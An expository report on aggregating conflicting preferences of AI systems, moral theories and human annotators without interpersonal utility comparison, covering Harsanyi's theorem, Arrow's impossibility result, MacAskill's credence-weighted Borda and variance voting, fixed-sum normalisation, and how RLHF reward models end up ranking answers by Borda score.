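# Aggregating Conflicting AI Values Without Interpersonal Utility Comparison

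## Why conflicting values have no common scale

Preference aggregation is the problem of combining the preferences of several agents who disagree into one decision or one ranking of the options. Nicolas de Condorcet and Jean-Charles de Borda pioneered the field that studies it, social choice theory, with their work on voting in eighteenth-century France, and Kenneth Arrow gave the field its modern form in 1951. In most of the literature the agents are people, but the mathematics applies to anything with a ranking of the options, such as AI systems with different goals, several value systems that one AI system must respect at once, or moral theories between which a decision-maker is undecided. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory*, Arrow's central result also applies to conflicting value rankings and to the several criteria of a single decision-maker.

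The obvious method is to assign a number to what each agent gets from each option, add up the numbers for each option, and choose the option with the highest total. This works only if all the agents' numbers are in the same units, so it requires interpersonal comparisons of utility, which are claims that one agent gains or loses more than another from a decision. (The word "interpersonal" is used even when the agents are not people.) The first problem with such claims is where the numbers come from.

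### How choices fix utilities, and what they leave open

A utility function represents an agent's preferences with numbers. If an agent prefers x to y and y to z, any three descending numbers will represent that ranking, such as 3, 2, 1 or 1000, 2, 1. In *Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, the economist John Harsanyi (2008) calls a utility function ordinal if only the order of its numbers has meaning, and cardinal if the sizes of the gaps between them do too. Ordinal information about an agent is therefore only its ranking of the options, while cardinal information also includes the sizes of the gaps on that agent's own scale.

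John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern found in the 1940s that an agent's choices between gambles can determine the sizes of the gaps between its options. Their method assigns utility 1 to the agent's best option and 0 to its worst. The agent then chooses between a middle option for certain and a gamble that yields the best option with probability p and the worst otherwise. The middle option's utility is the p at which the agent is indifferent, so if that is 60%, the utility is 0.6. If the agent's choices between gambles are coherent, as defined by von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms, it always chooses the gamble with the highest expected utility. The gaps then have a behavioural meaning, because the step from z up to y is larger than the step from y up to x exactly when the agent would rather have y for certain than an even chance of x or z.

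The 0 and 1 on an agent's utility scale are arbitrary. Multiplying all of the agent's utilities by a positive number and adding a constant, which is called rescaling, changes none of the agent's choices, including choices between gambles. Rescaling preserves the ratios between gaps in one agent's utilities, but not the sizes of the gaps. Celsius and Fahrenheit differ in the same way, but we can match those scales by putting both thermometers in the same water. We have no such shared reference for two agents when we can observe only their choices.

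In this example, three AI systems, A, B and C, must settle on one of three actions, x, y or z. Their utilities are as follows.

| | x | y | z |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 10 | 6 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 6 | 10 |
| C | 10 | 4 | 0 |
| Sum | 20 | 16 | 10 |
| Sum with B's numbers doubled | 20 | 22 | 20 |
| Sum with B's numbers tripled | 20 | 28 | 30 |

With the numbers as they stand, x has the highest sum. Double B's numbers and y has it; triple them and z has it. B's choices are the same each time, so no observation of B could reveal which row is the right one. If w is the factor on B's numbers, the sums are 20 for x, 10 + 6w for y and 10w for z. So x wins as long as w is below 5/3, y wins between 5/3 and 5/2, and z wins above that. Whoever sets w sets the exchange rate between B and the others, and in this example the exchange rate decides everything. (Adding a constant to B's numbers does no harm,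 since it raises all three sums equally. That is why Harsanyi holds that utilitarians need to compare utility differences across people but not utility levels.)

Giving every agent's utilities the same range, from 0 to 10, is also a choice of w, so the first row of sums is no more natural than the others. This choice counts the distance from worst to best equally for each agent, even if B is nearly indifferent to the whole matter in some sense that its choices don't capture.

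### Robbins and Harsanyi on comparing people

The British economist Lionel Robbins gave the classic statement of scepticism about comparing utility between people in his *Essay on the Nature and Significance of Economic Science* (1932). He was responding to the argument that transfers from rich to poor raise total utility because people value an extra pound less as their income rises. Robbins accepted that economists can test claims about one person's ranking by asking the person or watching what they choose. But he saw no comparable way to settle a disagreement about whether A gets more satisfaction from £1,000 a year than B gets from £2,000. A and B may each claim to get more, a blood test would not measure satisfaction, and no one can observe another person's mind by introspection. Robbins concluded that the comparison is "essentially normative" and has no place in pure science.

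Robbins was content for economists to assume that people have equal capacities for satisfaction, as long as they admitted that the justification for the assumption is "more ethical than scientific". Mises Wire's *The Problem of Measuring the Utility Gained from Taxes* quotes the evidence from a comment he published in 1938. Its publisher has no motive to soften his view, since it is an institute of the Austrian School, whose leading figures did want to ban comparisons of utility between people. Many readers have mistakenly taken Robbins to mean that such comparisons are meaningless. In terms of the example, he thought that somebody has to choose w, and that the choice is a value judgement.

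Harsanyi thought this conceded too much. A man with a spare ticket to a Mozart concert usually has some idea which of his friends would enjoy it most. On Harsanyi's account, people's utility functions differ because of their genes, education and experience. If we knew the psychological laws that connect such traits to satisfaction, a single function of a person's situation and traits would give everyone's utility on one scale. We know those laws badly, so our comparisons are often wrong, but they are still meaningful. He allowed that some comparisons are hard, such as judging how much devotees enjoy an esoteric abstract art that the observer doesn't respond to.

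This is a reasonable answer for two friends and a concert, but it relies on the friends' shared psychology. It is much less clear what could provide a basis for comparing a person's values with an AI system's, and moral theories have no psychology to share.

### Harsanyi's theorem

Harsanyi also proved the best-known result in favour of adding. In *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* (1955) he began from the admission that the naive sum of comparable utilities had not withstood the criticism of the Pareto school of economists. He then approached the sum from another side. Suppose that each agent chooses coherently between gambles, that the group does so too, and that whenever all the agents are indifferent between two gambles, the group is indifferent as well. Then the group's utility function W must have the form

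W = w₁u₁ + w₂u₂ + … + wₙuₙ

up to a constant, where u₁ to uₙ are the agents' utility functions and w₁ to wₙ are fixed weights. The reasoning runs roughly like this. By the indifference condition, the group's utility for a gamble can depend only on the agents' utilities for it. All of these are expected values, so a half-and-half mixture of two gambles averages the agents' utilities and must average the group's utility as well. A function that respects every such average is a weighted sum.

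A LessWrong post, *Harsanyi's Social Aggregation Theorem and what it means for CEV*, applies this to an AI that serves a whole population. (CEV, coherent extrapolated volition, is a proposal that such an AI should act on what people would want if they knew more and had thought for longer.) The post replaces Harsanyi's condition with one that is harder to reject, which is that if everybody prefers one option to another, so does the AI. It also assumes that at least one such pair of options exists, and then derives the original condition. Suppose everyone is indifferent between two options, but the AI strictly prefers the second. If the first is mixed with a tiny chance of something everyone likes, and the second with the same chance of something everyone likes less, everyone prefers the first mixture, so the AI must too. But if the chance were small enough, the AI's strict preference for the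 second option would make it prefer the second mixture, so it cannot have that strict preference. The post concludes that people who dislike adding utilities should come to accept it, since an AI with any other aim could choose something that is worse for everyone.

The theorem does not supply the weights, which the post describes only as "some set of scalars". A group that gives A, B and C the weights 1, 1 and 1 chooses x. With weights 1, 2 and 1 it chooses y, and with 1, 3 and 1 it chooses z. All three groups are coherent, and none overrides a unanimous preference. A weight by itself also doesn't measure how much an agent counts, because doubling B's utilities and halving B's weight leaves the group's choices unchanged. The problem of finding an exchange rate between utilities has therefore become the problem of choosing weights. Some weights may even be implicit in any efficient choice,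 no matter who made it or how.

The theorem's assumption that the group itself chooses coherently is also open to doubt. One commenter on the post imagines two agents, one that wants 90% of the universe made into paperclips and one that wants 90% made into staples. If they fight, each has a 30% chance of winning. An AI that leaves neither of them worse off in expectation than the fight has to prefer a coin toss between the two outcomes to either outcome for certain. An expected utility maximiser can't have that preference, because the expected utility of a coin toss is never higher than the utility of its better outcome. So a demand for fairness that many people would find reasonable conflicts with Harsanyi's premises. Someone replied that the agents can agree on the coin toss first and build a coherent AI according to how it lands. The commenter granted that this works technically but found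 it unsatisfying, since the agents would have done all the aggregating before the AI exists.

### Deciding from rankings alone

If the sizes of the numbers are the problem, a rule can use only each agent's ranking of the options. Under majority voting, the agents compare the options two at a time. A and C prefer x to y and B disagrees, so x beats y by two votes to one, and it beats z by the same margin. This makes x a Condorcet winner, an option that beats every other by majority.

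There is not always a Condorcet winner. A might still rank x first, then y, then z, while B ranks z first, then x, then y, and C ranks y first, then z, then x. Then A and B prefer x to y, A and C prefer y to z, and B and C prefer z to x. These majority preferences form a cycle, so majority voting doesn't determine what to do. How often cycles occur depends on how the agents' rankings are distributed. If all combinations of rankings are equally likely, cycles become probable in large electorates, but according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, even small systematic departures from that assumption can make them much rarer.

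The Borda count avoids cycles. Each voter gives an option one point for every option ranked below it, and the option with the highest total wins. In the original example, x gets two points each from A and C and none from B, for a total of four. Option y gets one point from each voter, for a total of three, and z gets two, both from B.

Both methods are scale-invariant, meaning that rescaling any one agent's utilities does not change the result. If B's utilities were multiplied by three million, x would still win. But the methods also ignore much real information. For example, A prefers y for certain to an even chance of x or z, while C prefers the gamble, yet A and C submit identical ballots.

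Pareto efficiency is a weaker standard that needs no voting. An option is Pareto efficient if no other option is better for someone and worse for nobody. This standard is hard to object to, but it rules out none of the three options in the example. Moving away from x hurts A and C, and moving away from z hurts B. Moving from y to x hurts B, and moving from y to z hurts A and C.

### Arrow's theorem

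Arrow asked which rules for turning individual rankings into a collective one are acceptable whatever the options are. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014) includes policies, candidates and distributions of income among its examples. Arrow set five conditions for an acceptable rule.

- Universal domain: the rule works for every possible combination of individual rankings.
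- Ordering: the collective ranking is complete and has no cycles. (Strictly, it is transitive: if x is at least as good as y and y at least as good as z, then x is at least as good as z.)
- Weak Pareto principle: if every agent strictly prefers x to y, the collective ranking has x above y.
- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: the collective ranking of x and y depends only on how the agents rank x against y, and not on where they put any third option.
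- Non-dictatorship: there is no agent whose strict preferences always become the collective ones, regardless of what everyone else prefers.

With two or more agents and three or more options, no rule meets all five conditions. Majority voting fails only the ordering condition.

Independence is the least obvious of the conditions, and the Borda count is the standard example of a rule that violates it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example with fifteen voters and four options, w, x, y and z. Six voters rank them x, z, w, y, eight rank them z, x, y, w, and one ranks them y, x, z, w. The Borda totals are 37 for z and 36 for x, with the others far behind, so z wins. Now the last voter changes to x, y, w, z. This voter still prefers x to z, and no other voter has changed their ranking, but the totals become 37 for x and 36 for z. The collective ranking of x and z has flipped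 because one voter moved y and w. A voter whose real ranking is the original one therefore gets a better result by submitting the false one. Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved in the 1970s that under any non-dictatorial rule that accepts all rankings, always names a single winner and can elect at least three different options, a voter can sometimes gain by misreporting their ranking.

### Why cardinal utilities do not help

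Arrow's impossibility result also holds for cardinal utilities, which contain more information than the rankings his rules use, for instance the difference between A's and C's attitudes to y. Amartya Sen showed this in 1970, and *Interpersonal Comparisons of What?* (Jean Baccelli, 2022) quotes his remark that "cardinality alone seems to kill no dragons". Sen's result requires that the outcome stay the same under any rescaling of any agent's utilities, and it keeps Arrow's other conditions.

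In the example, A's utilities for x and y are 10 and 6, and C's are 10 and 4, so C seems to have the larger gap. But multiplying C's utilities by 2/3 and adding 10/3, which is a legitimate rescaling, makes them 10 and 6 as well. A and C still differ on z, which C now values at 3⅓ and A at 0, but under independence the ranking of x against y cannot depend on z. A suitable rescaling can turn any two numbers in descending order into any other two in descending order. So for each pair taken alone, an agent's cardinal utilities provide only the order, and Arrow's theorem applies as before.

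Comparing utilities between agents would offer a way out of Arrow's result. If utility differences are comparable, the plain sum satisfies all the other conditions. If utility levels are comparable, so does maximin, the rule that ranks options by how the worst-off agent fares. Charles Blackorby and Walter Bossert (2004), in *Interpersonal comparisons of well-being*, consider such comparisons the most promising way out. Marc Fleurbaey and Peter Hammond, whose survey Baccelli takes as the consensus view, think the most promising move may instead be to drop independence. They regard comparable utilities as welcome where they exist but not indispensable. Their advice is more useful for agents that have no common scale, since Blackorby and Bossert's approach requires comparable utilities.

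The existing rules differ in which condition they sacrifice.

| Family of rules | What it uses | What it gives up |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pairwise majority voting | Rankings | Ordering (cycles can occur) |
| Majority voting where preferences are known to line up from left to right | Rankings | Universal domain |
| Unanimity (x ranks above y only if all agree) | Rankings | Ordering (many pairs stay unranked) |
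| Borda count | Rankings | Independence |
| Sum of utilities after stretching each agent's range to run from 0 to 1 | Cardinal utilities | Independence |
| A ranking fixed in advance | Nothing | Weak Pareto principle |
| One agent decides | One agent's ranking | Non-dictatorship |
| Plain sum, maximin | Comparable utilities | The ban on interpersonal comparison |

Duncan Black proved in 1948 that cycles cannot occur if the options can be arranged on a line so that each agent has a favourite point and likes options less the further they lie from it in either direction. With an odd number of agents, the middle agent's favourite is then the Condorcet winner. A, B and C satisfy this condition with the order x, y, z, because none of them puts y last. Their favourites are x, x and z, so the middle one is x, which majority voting also selects. Preferences over tax rates may often fit this pattern,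 but there is less reason to expect it of moral theories, which can disagree along several dimensions at once.

The sum with stretched ranges, or relative utilitarianism, is the cardinal counterpart of the Borda count. Each agent's worst option gets 0 and its best gets 1, so rescaling an agent's utilities has no effect. In the example, the totals are 2 for x, 1.6 for y and 1 for z. The rule violates independence because the extremes of an agent's range affect how much that agent's gap between two other options counts. The Nash product, which multiplies the agents' gains over what each gets if they reach no agreement, similarly depends on information beyond the two options being compared. Baccelli accepts that such rules don't need comparable utilities in Arrow and Sen's sense, but argues that they still compare ranks or shares of a range across agents.

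### Conflicts of interest and conflicts of judgement

Disagreements between agents can be of two kinds, which this report has not yet distinguished. In a conflict of interest, the agents want different things, and none of them need be mistaken. In a conflict of judgement, they are trying to answer the same question, and at least one of them is wrong. Matthew Adler (2016) draws a related distinction in *Aggregating Moral Preferences* between aggregating interests, which uses self-interested preferences, and aggregating moral views, which requires impartial ones. He treats voting rules as a separate problem, since an institution may want its rule to respect unanimity whatever the voters' motives.

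The same rule can work well for conflicts of judgement and poorly for conflicts of value. Condorcet's jury theorem supports majority voting for conflicts of judgement. If each voter has the same probability, above one half, of being right about a yes-or-no question, and the voters' errors are independent, then the majority is right more often than any single voter, and its reliability approaches certainty as the number of voters grows. For example, three voters who are each right 60% of the time produce a correct majority 64.8% of the time. The result depends heavily on independence, since three copies of one AI system that make the same mistakes are no more reliable than one copy.

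The majority has no such authority in conflicts of interest. Majority rule between two options does maximise total utility if everyone has the same amount at stake. Brighouse and Fleurbaey showed in 2010 that if stakes differ, the total is highest when each vote is weighted in proportion to the voter's stake. But measuring stakes brings back the original problem of comparing utilities between people.

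Even the Pareto principle is less convincing when preferences depend on judgements. Suppose two men both prefer to fight a duel because each overestimates his chance of winning. Their preference is unanimous, but it rests on beliefs that cannot both be true, so it would be odd to conclude from their agreement that the duel is good.

Conflicts between moral theories have features of both conflicts of judgement and conflicts of interest. Someone who is unsure whether a utilitarian or a Kantian theory is right can express that uncertainty as a credence in each theory, the probability that it is correct. But the theories also differ, as parties with competing interests do, on how much is at stake in a given choice. A credence of 60% in one theory does not determine how many units on its scale equal one unit on its rival's.

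## Ranking actions by moral theories: MacAskill's Borda proposal

Because credences are probabilities, someone unsure which moral theory is right could try to act on an expected value. The philosopher William MacAskill argues for doing this wherever possible in his Oxford doctoral thesis, *Normative Uncertainty* (2014). For each option, the decision-maker multiplies its choiceworthiness under each theory (the strength of the reasons for it according to that theory) by their credence in the theory, then adds up the results. They pick the option with the highest total.

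Some theories, though, only rank the options. In *Moral Uncertainty*, a book that builds on the thesis, MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020) suggest Kant's ethics as an example. On Kant's view, murder is worse than lying, and lying is worse than failing to help someone in need, but they think it makes no sense to ask which of the two differences is larger. Such a theory therefore provides no amounts to multiply.

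Other theories do have meaningful gaps but share no unit, even when they look closely related. Utilitarianism counts all gains in wellbeing equally, while prioritarianism gives more weight to gains for people who are worse off. Suppose the prioritarian values a life at the square root of its length. If we try to match the two theories on the value of saving one life, the exchange rate depends on whose life we pick. A drug that gives nine more years to someone who would otherwise die at 16 is worth 9 to the utilitarian and √25 − √16 = 1 to the prioritarian, so one prioritarian unit equals 9 utilitarian ones. If the patient would otherwise die at 64, the same nine years are worth √73 − √64, or about 0.54, to the prioritarian, so one prioritarian unit equals about 16.5 utilitarian ones.

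Some philosophers concluded that a person can't sensibly weigh moral theories against each other, and Edward Gracely recommended following the most probable one. MacAskill instead proposed using a different rule when the theories provide less information, and he looked for one in voting theory. He treats each theory as a voter whose number of votes is the credence in that theory.

### Why Borda

Take a case from the book. Julia, a judge, is very confident that a man accused of murder is innocent. If she acquits him today, the crowd outside will riot and several people will die. If she orders a retrial, a later court will acquit him, with a much lower risk of a riot. If she convicts him, the crowd will go home. She has credence in three theories, which give the options these Borda points:

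| Theory | Credence | Convict | Retrial | Acquit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A form of utilitarianism | 35% | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| A form of common-sense morality | 34% | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| A deontological theory | 31% | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Credence-weighted total | | 0.70 | 1.34 | 0.96 |

The rule MacAskill calls My Favourite Theory follows the theory with the highest credence, so under it Julia should convict. My Favourite Option picks the option most likely to be best, which is again conviction, at 35%. Both rules ignore how the theories rank options below first place, even though Julia is 65% confident that conviction is her worst option and certain that a retrial is at least second best.

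My Favourite Theory also depends on how we count theories. If Julia divided her 35% equally between two versions of utilitarianism that agree about this case, common-sense morality would become her favourite theory and she should order a retrial, although her beliefs about the three options would be the same.

The credence-weighted Borda rule multiplies each theory's points by the credence in it and chooses the option with the highest total, which here is the retrial. Majority voting would also choose the retrial, since it beats conviction by 65% to 35% and acquittal by 69% to 31%. MacAskill prefers Borda because majority methods can respond in the wrong direction when credences change.

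In the book's example, Jane, a military commander, has to get aid through enemy territory. She can bomb a hospital to distract the enemy, bomb a munitions factory, go in moderately armed, or go in heavily armed. New arguments then make her more confident in the last of her five theories, while the ratios between her credences in the other four stay the same.

| Theory | Before (of 16) | After (of 20) | Ranking, best first |
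| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Utilitarianism | 5 | 5 | hospital, factory, moderate arms, heavy arms |
| Partialist consequentialism | 3 | 3 | heavy arms, hospital, factory, moderate arms |
| Mild non-consequentialism | 3 | 3 | heavy arms, hospital, moderate arms, factory |
| Moderate non-consequentialism | 4 | 4 | factory, moderate arms, heavy arms, hospital |
| Thoroughgoing non-consequentialism | 1 | 5 | moderate arms, heavy arms, factory, hospital |

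No option beats all the others, so a majority method needs a way to break the cycle. The Simpson–Kramer method picks the option whose worst defeat is smallest. At first it picks heavy arms, which loses at most by 10 to 6. After Jane becomes more confident in the last theory, it picks the factory, whose worst defeats are by 11 to 9, even though that theory ranks the factory below heavy arms. Becoming more confident in a theory can therefore lead to an option that the theory ranks lower. Hervé Moulin proved that every rule that always chooses a Condorcet winner when there is one has this defect in some cases. Borda doesn't have it. Here, its winner changes from the hospital, which the last theory ranks worst, to heavy arms, which that theory ranks second.

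My Favourite Option passes this test as well, since it also gives points for positions in a ranking (one for first place and none for the rest). Borda is the only such rule that satisfies cancellation, which requires all the options to tie if the decision-maker thinks, for every pair, that either option is equally likely to be the better one. This condition can be doubted, because with 50% credence in the ranking x, y, z and 50% in z, y, x, many people would choose y as the safe compromise, whereas Borda gives all three the same score. MacAskill and colleagues reply that preferring y is a kind of risk aversion, and that their default for expected choiceworthiness is risk neutrality.

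Voters can manipulate a Borda count by misreporting their rankings, but this does no harm here. Moral theories are not agents and can't misreport, and a decision-maker who misstates a theory's ranking deceives only herself. Whoever draws up the list of options still has a great deal of influence over the result.

### Splitting an option

Sophie sees a runaway train heading for five people. She can do nothing, flick a switch that diverts it onto a track where it will kill one person, or push a large man into its path, which will kill him and stop the train. She has 40% credence in utilitarianism, which ranks the options, from best to worst, as switch, push, nothing. She has 30% credence in a simple Kantian theory that ranks doing nothing first and the other two equal, and 30% in a more sophisticated one that ranks them nothing, switch, push. To deal with ties, the rule now gives an option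 one point for each option below it and subtracts one for each option above it. Weighted by her credences, flicking the switch wins with 0.5, against 0.4 for doing nothing and −0.9 for pushing.

Now suppose Sophie can flick the switch left or right, with the same effect. Utilitarianism now ranks three options above doing nothing instead of two, and the Kantian theories rank three below it. The score for doing nothing rises to 0.6, while the score for each way of flicking the switch stays at 0.5. Under the Borda rule, Sophie should therefore do nothing and let five people die because there are two equivalent ways to flick the switch.

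In voting theory, an option nearly identical to another is called a clone, and clones cause similar trouble in the reward models used to train language models. MacAskill and colleagues correct for clones with a measure over the options, an idea they credit to Owen Cotton-Barratt. The measure gives each option a size, and the sizes add up to 1. An option's score is the total size of the options below it minus the total size of those above it. If the three original options each have size 1/3, the two ways of flicking the switch share 1/3 between them, and flicking the switch wins by the same margin as before the option was split.

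The measure makes the rule consistent under splitting, but somebody has to supply it, and it can decide the result. Give the four options a quarter each, and doing nothing wins again, by 0.15 to 0.125. To prefer thirds to quarters, Sophie needs a judgement that left and right are one course of action and pushing is another. That is easy in her case, but much less so when the options are, say, a hundred overlapping drafts of a policy. (One proposal for choosing an AI system's whole course of behaviour uses volume as the measure.)

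Even with a measure, the result depends on which options are available, as it does under any rule that violates independence. MacAskill and colleagues give the example of a manager choosing among three job applicants. The third wins with 1.1 points, against 1.0 for the first and 0.9 for the second, but if the first withdraws, the second beats the third by 60% to 40%. Scoring over every conceivable option would prevent such reversals, but nobody could work out the scores, so MacAskill and colleagues tentatively accept the reversals.

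### Equal say for theories with incomparable scales

Borda uses only rankings, so it discards information when theories have cardinal scales. Suppose two equally probable theories value three options at 10, 9, 0 and at 0, 90, 100. The middle option is close to the best under both theories, yet all three options get the same Borda score. Ted Lockhart had earlier proposed giving all theories the same range over the available options, as relative utilitarianism does for agents. This range normalisation rescales the second theory's values to 0, 9, 10, so the middle option wins with a total of 18, against 10 for each of the others.

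Lockhart defended range normalisation as a form of fair competition between theories. Andrew Sepielli objected that the choice of the range is arbitrary, because one could just as well equalise the distance from the average to the best option. On fairness, he replied that theories, unlike people, can't be treated unfairly. MacAskill and colleagues agree that fairness doesn't determine how much is at stake, but they think that where there is no fact about how two theories' scales compare, the method should not favour one theory over the other in advance. They call this principle "equal say" and argue that range normalisation violates it.

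Suppose someone has 1% credence in an absolutist theory that divides all acts into permissible and forbidden, and 99% in a utilitarian theory whose worst possible outcome is ten billion people living in agony. If the theories are scaled so that the gap between the best and worst options across all possible decisions is the same for both, lying to a murderer is as bad on the absolutist theory as ten billion lives of agony are on the utilitarian one. The person would then follow the absolutist theory in almost every decision, despite having only 1% credence in it.

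Their alternative, variance voting, gives each theory's values the same variance, which is the average squared distance from the mean. To do this, they divide each theory's values by their standard deviation, the square root of the variance. They then maximise expected choiceworthiness. An absolutist theory puts nearly all options at one end of its scale or the other, so its variance is large for its range, and the rule shrinks that range.

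The book gives two arguments that equal say requires equal variance. One is geometric. With two options, each theory is a point whose coordinates are the values it assigns to them. A theory on the diagonal values both options equally and has no influence on the choice, so a theory's distance from the diagonal measures its influence. With any number of options, a theory's standard deviation is proportional to its distance from the nearest theory that values all options equally. But this argument relies on straight-line distance. If we measured distance by the largest difference on any one option, the same argument would support equalizing the range, as Lockhart proposes.

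The other argument, which the book presents as more compelling, concerns voting power. If we start out knowing nothing about how credence is distributed, a tiny increase in any theory's credence should improve the expected decision by the same amount, judged by that theory's own values. Cotton-Barratt proved that only variance normalisation achieves this, provided that the same scale is used to make decisions and to measure the improvement.

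The three AI systems A, B and C from the earlier example all have a range of 10 and a standard deviation of about 4.11. Range and variance normalisation therefore both set the exchange rate w at 1, and x wins, as in the original sum. The two methods give different results if B values y as highly as z, which makes its utilities 0, 10, 10. Range normalisation still sets w at 1, and x and y tie at 20. But B's standard deviation rises to 4.71, so variance normalisation lowers w to 0.87. That reduces y's total to 18.7, and x wins.

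Normalizing theories by variance has the same problem with cloned options as Borda and needs the same measure over options to fix it. In one of the book's examples, two theories each have a variance of 54, but listing one option twice changes the variances to 59.2 and 66.2.

### Fixed sums

Leicht (2023), in *Fixed-Sum Choiceworthiness Distribution in Maximizing Expected Choiceworthiness*, proposes that every theory should distribute the same total s over the options. If a theory's original values are c₁ to cₙ, none of them negative, option i receives

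Cᵢ = s · cᵢ / (c₁ + c₂ + … + cₙ).

This corresponds to cumulative voting, in which each voter distributes a fixed number of votes among the candidates as they like. Leicht interprets equal say as an equal number of votes, an idea he draws from the moral parliament, but his version has no delegates who bargain.

His method also lets the stakes differ between theories. Suppose one option is a world of a trillion people at wellbeing 100 and the other is a world of a hundred people at 101. With s = 100, a theory that values total wellbeing gives almost all its votes to the first world, while a theory that values average wellbeing splits them 49.75 to 50.25. The total view then wins at any credence above about half a percent. With only two options, variance voting would give both theories the same gap between the worlds, and the more probable theory would win.

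The difficulty is the zero point. Here are the three AI systems again, with s = 100:

| | x | y | z |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 62.5 | 37.5 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 37.5 | 62.5 |
| C | 71.4 | 28.6 | 0 |
| Total | 133.9 | 103.6 | 62.5 |
| Total after adding 10 to all of A's and C's utilities | 88.9 | 104.1 | 107.0 |

Adding 10 to an agent's utilities is only a rescaling, but here it changes the winner from x to z. The fixed sum is therefore not scale-invariant, unlike Borda, range normalisation and variance voting. Leicht takes the zero from each theory as a way of expressing how much is at stake, and regards theories without a natural zero as a rare edge case. But agents that we know only through their choices normally have no natural zero.

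MacAskill and colleagues make a different objection, that normalisations of this type favour theories with one outstanding option. A theory whose 100 votes are split 97, 1, 1, 1 has much more influence on which option wins than one whose votes are split 33, 32, 32, 3. Leicht agrees that this happens but doesn't consider it a flaw, since he thinks a theory that ranks one option far above the rest should count for more when the task is to find the best option.

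### Objections to turning ranks into numbers

Leicht also uses Borda's equal steps for ordinal theories. He reports Christian Tarsney's objection that such numbers misrepresent a theory that doesn't specify the size of the gaps between actions. Leicht replies that equal steps are the neutral guess, and that an ordinal theory gives no grounds for preferring other numbers. This defends equal steps only against unequal ones, and doesn't show that an ordinal theory's ranks should be added to a cardinal theory's values.

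When someone has credence in both ordinal and cardinal moral theories, MacAskill and colleagues tentatively combine them in one sum. They give the ordinal theories their Borda scores, equalise the variances of these scores and of the cardinal theories' values, and maximise the expectation. They deny that the scores represent choiceworthiness and treat the procedure only as a way of reaching a decision.

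Tarsney found a problem with this procedure that arises even when all the theories are cardinal. Suppose a decision-maker has 4/9 credence in a theory that values three options at 20, 10 and 0. The other 5/9 is in a theory whose values depend on an unknown fact. They are 20, 10 and 0 if the fact holds (credence 2/9) and 0, 10 and 20 if it doesn't (credence 3/9). The second theory's expected values are 8, 10 and 12, a slight preference for the third option. Variance normalisation gives these values the same variance as the first theory's, and the third option wins. If the decision-maker then learns that the fact does not hold, the credences become 4/7 and 3/7, and the first option moves from last to first because a possibility in which it was the best has been ruled out. MacAskill and colleagues' favoured response is to take the expectation over theories and facts together. They acknowledge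 that this overrides any moral theory that has its own view about risk.

Jennifer Carr, in *The Hard Problem of Intertheoretic Comparisons*, shares the worry about assigning numbers to ordinal theories, but also doubts that credible theories are ever merely ordinal. She considers three options: giving $5,000 to a malaria charity, giving it $4,999, and bombing a school. A merely ordinal theory could rank these correctly but could not represent the second as slightly worse than the first and the third as far worse than either. Carr finds this absurd and suggests that a rational person might never give such a theory any credence.

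Carr instead represents a theory's choiceworthiness by a range of admissible numbers, as one might give Chile's latitude as a range. The range can be narrow for a precise theory and unlimited for one that only ranks options. This avoids inventing gaps between options, but it often leaves more choices undecided. When theories only rank options, the rules that still work generally forbid only options that some alternative matches or beats on every theory. Julia has no such option, so she could convict, acquit or order a retrial. Carr responds that if this seems too permissive, the theories probably contain more than a ranking.

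## Language models trained on people's comparisons

MacAskill proposed the Borda count for decision-makers who know they are combining conflicting rankings. Developers of language models have used a very similar method for years, mostly without choosing it. They want a model whose answers people like, but people like different answers, and the standard training method turns this disagreement into a single score per answer. An and Du (2026), in *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice*, see this as a general pattern in machine learning, in which the loss function a developer minimises acts as a voting rule even if the developer meant to stay neutral about how to weigh people against each other.

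### How the training works

The method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). It starts with a language model that can already write fluent text.

1. Annotators read a prompt with two possible answers and pick the better one.
2. The developers fit a reward model, which takes a prompt and an answer and outputs a number, the reward. They adjust it until the answers that annotators picked tend to get higher rewards than the ones they rejected.
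3. The developers train the language model to write answers with high rewards, with a penalty for moving too far from the original model.

The reward model relies on an assumption called the Bradley–Terry model, which is that answer y beats answer z with probability σ(r(y) − r(z)), where r is the reward and σ(t) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ). Equal rewards give each answer a 50% chance. A lead of 1 gives the better answer 73%, and a lead of 2 gives it 88%. If y⁺ is the answer an annotator picked and y⁻ the one they rejected, the loss is the sum over all comparisons of

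log(1 + e^−(r(y⁺) − r(y⁻))).

A comparison adds 0.13 to the loss if the reward model scores the chosen answer 2 points above the rejected one, and 2.13 if it scores the chosen answer 2 points below.

If all annotators share the same preferences but sometimes make mistakes, minimising this loss is ordinary statistical estimation, and disagreement is noise around a true reward. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, point out that when annotators want different things, the same calculation aggregates their preferences.

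In the last step, the developers maximise the average reward minus λ times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far the model's probabilities have moved from the original ones. At the optimum, each answer's new probability is proportional to its old probability times e^(r/λ), where r is the answer's reward. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), a popular alternative, trains the language model on the comparisons without a separate reward model and gives the same result in the idealised setting used below.

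### Why the rewards follow the Borda count

Suppose that the developers have unlimited comparisons and that the reward model can give every answer any number it likes. Let P(y ≻ z) be the share of annotators who prefer y to z, and let D(y) be the probability that y comes up as a candidate for comparison. The derivative of the average loss with respect to r(y) is then

D(y) · [average over z of σ(r(y) − r(z)) − average over z of P(y ≻ z)].

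This must be zero at the minimum, so the two averages are equal. The average of P(y ≻ z) is how often y beats a randomly drawn rival, which is its Borda score on a scale from 0 to 1. The other average is the win rate that the reward model predicts for y, and it rises whenever r(y) rises. Ranking answers by reward therefore gives the same order as ranking them by Borda score.

The three AI systems A, B and C can serve as annotators. Each of the pairs x–y, x–z and y–z splits two to one in favour of the first answer, so the average win rates are 67% for x, 50% for y and 33% for z. The fitted rewards are 0.47, 0 and −0.47, which imply that x beats y 61% of the time and z 72% of the time. The true figure is 67% in both cases, so both predictions are wrong, but their average is right, and minimizing the loss only requires each answer's average predicted win rate to match its actual one.

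Ernst Zermelo published the equation behind this result in a 1929 paper on scoring tournaments. Siththaranjan and colleagues restated the result for RLHF almost a century later.

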